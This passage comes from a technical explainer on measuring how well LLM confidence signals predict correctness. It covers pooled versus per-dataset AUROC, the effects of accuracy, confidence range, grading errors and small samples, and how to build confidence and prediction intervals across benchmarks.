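| Hard dataset, right answers | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Hard dataset, wrong answers | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| AUROC within each dataset | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Within each dataset, Signal A ranks every wrong answer above every right answer, and Signal B ranks every right answer above every wrong one. When the datasets are pooled, however, Signal A's AUROC is well above chance and Signal B's is below chance. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

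For this reason, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) argue in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* against using pooled AUROC as a summary. They tested models on UNO-Bench, whose four parts ask about sound, images and video. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on the open-ended questions to over 80% on the visual ones. The table compares two signals for one of the models they tested, MiniCPM-o 4.5. For the verbalised confidence, the model was given the question and its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

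| Part of UNO-Bench | AUROC, verbalised confidence | AUROC, agreement among six samples |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| Visual | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| Audio and visual, multiple choice | 0.633 | 0.546 |
| Audio and visual, open-ended | 0.593 | 0.678 |
| Average of the four parts | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| All questions pooled | 0.698 | 0.638 |

Verbalised confidence clearly leads in the pooled results but not in the average. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that the model states higher confidence on the parts where it succeeds more often, which raises the pooled score as if the model were separating right answers from wrong ones.

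That is only part of the explanation, because the average also gives the open-ended part, with 200 test questions, the same weight as the visual part, with 1,184. Weighting the four parts by their number of questions gives about 0.675 for verbalised confidence and 0.654 for agreement. Nearly half of the drop from 0.698 to 0.656 therefore comes from the extra weight on the open-ended part, where verbalised confidence did badly.

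Averaging across datasets can also hide failures. For answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreement among samples had an average AUROC of 0.593. The AUROC was 0.723 on visual questions but 0.451 on audio questions, where the samples agreed slightly more when the model was wrong. Reporting each dataset separately avoids both problems.

Pooling can also create relations that do not exist within any group. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which features of questions were associated with disagreement between a model's verbalised confidence and its other confidence signals. When all nine groups of answers were pooled, questions that contained digits or several named entities showed different patterns of disagreement, but no feature had a significant effect within any single group. The groups are small, averaging about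 90 answers, so the tests could have missed a real effect. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: these features were more common in some groups than in others, and the groups differed in difficulty.

### When a ranking of questions is enough

A user deciding when the model should abstain or which answers to check may need only a ranking of questions by difficulty, because the aim is to find the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. Pooled AUROC is the right measure for this if the test has the same mix of questions as the user's work. Difficulty alone can be almost enough to predict correctness. The proxy's AUROC was 0.981 on the MATH replies, which means that whether this model answered correctly depended almost entirely on the problem.

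Zhou and colleagues used early confidence to decide how many replies to draw before taking a majority vote. They kept sampling until 32 replies had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 replies. This cut generated tokens by 82.4% compared with always drawing 256, while accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. But drawing 32 replies to every question, without any confidence signal, used even fewer tokens and gave an accuracy of 78.27%.

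Choosing among several replies to one question requires a signal that separates right replies from wrong ones to that same question. When Zhou and colleagues gave replies with a higher logit gap over their last 500 tokens more weight in a vote, accuracy rose from 78.44% to 79.54%. Four of the five models improved, so even a weak signal can help a little. The benefit also depends on how often each answer occurs. If four replies give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and a fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the weights rank the right reply above every wrong one.

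A model that ranks questions well may have some information about its own abilities, if the ranking reflects what is hard for that model in particular, as the cross-model tests of P(IK) were meant to show. But this information would be about how well the model usually does on such questions, so it would not let the model detect a slip on a question it usually gets right.

Ranking by difficulty also stops working when all the questions are hard in ways that the signal doesn't detect. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested three signals based on the probabilities of a model's first answer token. Their AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.89 on MedQA's medical questions and MMLU-Pro's general questions, but between 0.45 and 0.47 on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three datasets. Five methods of correcting the scores failed to produce a useful ranking there.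 Using these signals to decide which MedXpertQA answers to check would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

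## Why a correlation found on one dataset shrinks on another

Most drops between datasets are smaller than the one on MedXpertQA and harder to interpret. A confidence signal can look worse on a new dataset because the model is more accurate there, because its confidences are closer together, because the answer key contains mistakes, because the test is small, or because researchers picked the first dataset for its good result. None of these requires any change in what the model knows about itself. (Pooling, ties and changes of prompt, covered earlier, can also move the figure.)

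The calculations below use one invented model to illustrate how large each effect can be. The model's confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same standard deviation, and its average is one standard deviation higher for right answers. Its AUROC is 0.76, and if it gets half its answers right, Pearson's $r$ between confidence and correctness is 0.45. Real confidences bunch near the top of the scale, so the sizes are only a rough guide.

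### A change in accuracy

Let $d$ be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. For two normal curves of equal width,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy does not appear in this formula, but it does appear in the formula for $r$ given at the start. Let $p$ be the accuracy and $s$ the standard deviation within each group. The two averages then differ by $ds$, and the overall variance is $s^2+p(1-p)d^2s^2$, the spread within the groups plus the spread between them. Substituting these gives

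$$r=\frac{ds\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{s^2+p(1-p)d^2s^2}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+\dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, use this formula to explain why psychologists can reach different conclusions from the same data. With $d=1$, the formula gives these values.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
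| 95% | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The correlation can therefore fall by half when a model is tested on an easier dataset, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The correlation can also be higher for the model whose confidence separates them less well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.806 on MMLU with 95.1% accuracy, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.25. The invented model has a lower AUROC but a higher $r$ at 50% accuracy.

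Published tables for converting AUROC to $r$ can mislead for the same reason. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) lists the $r$ for each AUROC, but only for groups of equal size. For a model with 90% accuracy, that table would convert an AUROC of 0.76 to an $r$ of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) points out this limitation and adds columns for other group sizes.

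The lower correlation does reflect a difference that matters to users, since a low-confidence answer is less likely to be wrong when overall accuracy is higher. Suppose a user checks every answer whose confidence is below the average for wrong answers. This catches half of the wrong answers and also flags 16% of the right ones. At 50% accuracy, 76% of the flagged answers are wrong. At 95% accuracy, only 14% are, so the user has to check about seven answers to find one mistake. McGrath and Meyer conclude that neither kind of measure is better for every purpose. AUROC is better for testing whether the model's self-knowledge has changed, because a change in accuracy alone doesn't affect it.

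A change in accuracy also changes calibration. Suppose answers with 50% confidence are right half the time on a dataset where the model's accuracy is 50%. If accuracy rises to 90% and the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same, answers with 50% confidence will be right 90% of the time. In practice, the effect can depend on the direction of transfer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that correction curves fitted on one mathematics dataset often transfer asymmetrically, so a curve fitted on one dataset may work on another even when the reverse fails.

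### A narrower range of confidence

If all the questions in a dataset are about equally hard, a model has little reason to vary its confidence, and a small range of confidence can't explain much of the difference between right and wrong answers. To estimate the effect, suppose that correctness rises in a straight line with confidence, with slope $b$ and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$r^2=\frac{b^2s_c^2}{b^2s_c^2+\sigma^2}$$

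where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the confidences. An $r$ of 0.45 means that confidence accounts for a fifth of the variance, one part against four parts of noise. Halving the spread of confidence cuts that one part to a quarter, so $r^2$ is 0.25/4.25 and $r$ is 0.24. For any ratio $u$ between the new spread and the old one, the same reasoning gives a formula that goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903:

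$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Correctness scored as 0 or 1 fits these assumptions only roughly. Its variance is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, so the noise can't stay the same when the spread of confidence changes. If accuracy stays at 50% and the slope is unchanged, $r$ falls in proportion to the spread, so halving the spread lowers $r$ from 0.45 to 0.22.

AUROC also falls, from 0.76 to about 0.63, because a narrower range affects it, though a change in accuracy does not. Salgado notes that the same problem occurs in studies of people, where an AUROC calculated only on a selected group, such as the most violent offenders, underestimates the value for everyone. A wider range can raise AUROC, as it probably did for the trivia-trained P(IK) predictor on arithmetic.

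*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports figures for two datasets. In a graduate course, 53 participants sampled GPT-4.1 models 50 times on each of their assigned questions. The confidence signal was agreement among the 50 answers, and the label was whether the most common answer was right.

| Model | Mean agreement, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Spearman correlation, GPQA | Mean agreement, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Spearman correlation, AIME |
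|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, first comparison | 0.83 | 51% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 32% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second comparison | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

The correlation was always lower on GPQA than on AIME. A narrow range of agreement may be one cause, since agreement was much closer to its maximum on GPQA. The answer format may also matter. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a model rarely repeats the same answer many times by guessing, but GPQA has only four options, which makes repeats more likely. Accuracy can't explain the lower correlation, because it was closer to 50% on GPQA, which should have raised the correlation.

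GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are easier to compare because they answered the same GPQA questions with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of its results, and 48% of those were wrong. The questions were no more uniform in difficulty for GPT-4.1 than for mini, so the narrow range of agreement here is a weakness of the signal. To check for this on a new dataset, researchers can measure how much a model's success rate over repeated answers varies from question to question. If it varies as much as on the old dataset but confidence varies less, the signal fails to capture some real differences in difficulty.

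### Grading errors

If a model gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers, and a grader mislabels 5% of each, the grader marks 45 right answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as right. Of the 140 answers marked wrong, 45 are actually right, so high confidence in them would be justified.

Let $\pi$ be the share of truly right answers among those marked right, and $\pi'$ the share among those marked wrong. If the grading errors have nothing to do with confidence,

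$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{marked}}=\tfrac12+(\pi-\pi')\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

This follows from a theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). For the invented model, 5% random errors have these effects.

| True accuracy | Answers marked wrong that are actually right | True AUROC | AUROC from the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 32% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
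| 95% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Mistakes in an answer key usually make right answers look wrong, rather than wrong answers look right. The same rate of these grading errors lowers the measured AUROC more as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while right answers marked wrong do not. If 5% of right answers are marked wrong and no wrong answers are marked right, the measured AUROC is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.68 at 90%.

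Several audits from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how many errors real datasets contain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to be marked correct. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined the test set of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies labeled to show which one people preferred.

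| Audit | Items found faulty | What limits the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel | 81% of flagged items and 3% of the others | Includes questions with no single best answer; a language model made the reference judgements |
| *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* | 279 of 1,047 (26.6%) | An automated audit called them likely errors; physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed |
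| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 23.8% of about 1,000 checked items | Covers only suspicious items, so it isn't a rate for whole benchmarks |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | 191 of 8,552 (2.2%) | Checked only the 450 most suspicious pairs, so the true rate is probably higher |

Land and Bikel flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they analysed, and their two rates imply that about 6 or 7% of those items were faulty. An error rate of 5% is therefore realistic, and some benchmarks are much worse. If all the MedCalc flags were correct and unrelated to confidence, the AUROC of a model that was truly right 90% of the time would fall from 0.76 to 0.58. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found substantial errors in every public benchmark it reviewed for that task, and notes that research on detecting errors depends even more on correct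 labels than comparisons of accuracy do.

The program that grades answers against the key adds its own mistakes. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automated grading, only 14 checked the grader against human judgements.

They then had people mark answers from four small models to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. They ranked seven confidence signals by AUROC, first with the human marks and then with various automated graders. The most informative signals usually fell the most under automated grading. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the signal that ranked first with human marks fell to about sixth with graders of medium or poor quality.

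The formula above predicts part of this, because the loss is proportional to how far the true AUROC is above 0.5. But grading errors unrelated to confidence would, on average, leave the order unchanged. Some of the errors were therefore probably related to the signals, as Santilli and colleagues had found with answer length. The ranks also exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a signal in first place can only move down and each ranking is based on only 100 questions.

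### Too few wrong answers

Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model gets 20 of them wrong. The usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, known as the Hanley–McNeil formula, is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_r-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_w-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_r\,n_w}$$

Here $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than both of two random wrong ones. For the invented model, both are about 0.63. The standard error is then 0.056, so the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.76 is about 0.65 to 0.87.

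Many researchers use the formula's shortcuts, $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which need only the AUROC and give ±0.09 here. Treating wrong answers as the group to detect and swapping the two counts gives ±0.13 for the same data, because the shortcuts don't assume curves of equal width.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. With 2,000 questions and still only 20 mistakes, the interval barely shrinks, to ±0.10, whereas with 200 questions and 100 mistakes it is ±0.07. A benchmark on which a model is nearly always right therefore can't show much about whether the model's confidence predicts correctness, however many questions the benchmark has.

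The difference between AUROCs measured on two datasets includes sampling error from both. If each dataset has 180 right and 20 wrong answers, the AUROCs must differ by about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a drop from 0.76 to 0.65 would not be enough.

Real tests can be even smaller. Ding compared three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The Spearman correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57), 0.21 for verbalised confidence (−0.10 to 0.49) and 0.19 for P(True) (−0.10 to 0.45). The order of the three could easily change on another 50 questions. The intervals may also be wrong with so few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation to calculate intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

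Repeating an analysis many times on the same questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new questions. Ghinassi and colleagues averaged their results over 100 random runs and reported the variation between runs separately from the intervals for new questions. Adding runs reduces that variation but doesn't narrow the intervals, which requires more questions.

### Repeated answers to the same question

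If the researchers draw ten answers to each of the 200 questions, they have 2,000 answers, perhaps 200 of them wrong, and the formula above gives an interval of only ±0.03. But if the model repeats the same answer to a question with the same confidence every time, the extra answers add no information, and the correct interval is still ±0.11. For real answers, the correct interval is somewhere between the two, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for average scores.

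One solution is to resample whole questions. A program draws 200 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all ten answers to each, and recalculates the AUROC. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this 20,000 times to test whether a model's activations improve the detection of wrong answers. It uses the same draws for the predictors with and without activations, so a draw with unusually easy questions affects both alike.

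Ignoring the grouping can make intervals far too narrow. In one simulation in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), where all the members of a group were equally correlated, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 60.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for intervals that allowed for the groups. The simulation measured a classification score rather than AUROC. In another simulation, with a different pattern of correlation, the ordinary intervals did as well as the others, so the effect of ignoring the grouping depends on how the answers are related.

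Researchers also have to decide which groups to resample. In Ding's data, each participant ran many questions, and several participants often ran the same one. For GPT-4.1 nano on AIME, the correlation of 0.47 had an interval of 0.38 to 0.54 when Ding resampled questions, and 0.25 to 0.64 when he resampled participants and then questions within each participant. Because participants wrote their own prompts, the wider interval better indicates what another person would find with a different prompt.

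### Choosing the best result

Suppose a signal's true AUROC is 0.76 on each of five datasets, and researchers who test it on all five report only the highest estimate. The highest of five independent normal values is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 0.056, the reported AUROC would average about 0.825. If someone repeats the test with new questions from the same dataset, the result should average 0.76 and will be lower than the reported figure five times out of six.

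If the true correlation is the same on every dataset, the dataset with the highest result should drop when tested again, and the one with the lowest should rise by the same amount. If the true correlations differ, the dataset with the highest result is more likely to have a higher true correlation, so the expected drop is smaller. Results also drop when researchers pick the best-scoring prompt, model or network layer and test it again.

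Ding's comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini may be an example. In the original GPQA data, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.15 lower than mini's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.27 when resampling questions). Ding chose to highlight this comparison after seeing earlier analyses. When he reran it on 48 questions with recorded model versions and one fixed prompt, the gap was 0.06. The new interval ran from 0.37 lower to 0.26 higher, so the rerun is consistent with both the original gap and no gap.

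Correcting for the number of comparisons reduces false claims that one model is better than another. *evalci* (2026) describes model-comparison software that applies this correction to every comparison the user runs, including those the user might leave out of a report. The correction doesn't lower the winner's estimate, however. That requires testing the winner on new questions.

### Checking for a real loss

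Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so a researcher who finds a lower figure on a new dataset can test them one by one.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the AUROC is unchanged, and whether $r$ matches the value the formula gives at the new accuracy |
| Narrower range | The spread of confidence on both datasets, and the spread of success rates over repeated answers |
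| Grading errors | Human marks for a random sample of answers from both datasets |
| Sampling error | The interval for the difference, with whole questions resampled |
| Selection | The result on new questions from the first dataset |

For example, suppose $r$ is 0.45 on a dataset with 50% accuracy and 0.29 on one with 90% accuracy. If the AUROC is 0.76 on both, the change in accuracy explains the whole drop in $r$. If the AUROC on the second is 0.68, random grading errors of 5% would be enough to explain the lower AUROC, and regrading a sample would show whether there are such errors. If the grades are correct, the spread of difficulty is similar, and the interval for the difference in AUROC excludes zero, the signal has probably become less informative.

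An even better comparison keeps the dataset fixed and changes only the predictor. The 2022 P(IK) results allow this for LAMBADA, where the AUROC was 0.606 after training on trivia and 0.853 when the training included LAMBADA. Both predictors predicted the same model's success on the same questions, so differences in accuracy, difficulty or grading can't explain the gap. The trivia predictor really did lose much of its value on LAMBADA, because what it had learned from trivia transferred poorly. The information it needed was still available, since the model could learn to predict its own success there.

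### A prediction interval for the next dataset

When researchers have results from several datasets, they often report the average with a confidence interval. That interval describes the average over many similar datasets. Somebody about to use the model on one new dataset needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the differences between datasets. If $k$ datasets have a mean AUROC of $\bar A$ and a standard deviation of $s$, a simple version is

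$$\bar A\pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1k}$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution, 2.78 for five datasets. The formula assumes that the AUROCs follow a normal curve and that the new dataset is of the same general kind and of similar size.

Plaut and colleagues' test of fourteen models shows how much this matters. These are the intervals for two of the models, calculated from their AUROCs on the five multiple-choice datasets.

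| Model | Mean AUROC | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.855 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.59–0.83 | 0.42–1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.75 on a sixth dataset would be within the range expected from GPT-4 Turbo's first five results, even though it would look like a clear drop. For Llama 3 8B, the range expected from five datasets includes results below chance. With twenty datasets and the same standard deviation, GPT-4 Turbo's interval for the average would shrink from ±0.06 to ±0.02, but its prediction interval for a new dataset would shrink only from ±0.14 to ±0.10, because the datasets would still differ from each other.

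Plaut and colleagues had 817 to 6,000 questions per dataset, so chance probably accounts for little of the variation. With small datasets it can account for most of it. Suppose five tests each have a standard error of 0.056 and their AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.07. Subtracting the squares gives an estimate of the true variance between datasets:

$$0.07^2-0.056^2\approx0.0018$$

This corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.04, and nearly two thirds of the observed variance is sampling error. With only five datasets, this estimate is very uncertain. Even a reliable estimate would not separate differences in self-knowledge from differences in difficulty, guessing or grading, so the checks on each dataset are still necessary.
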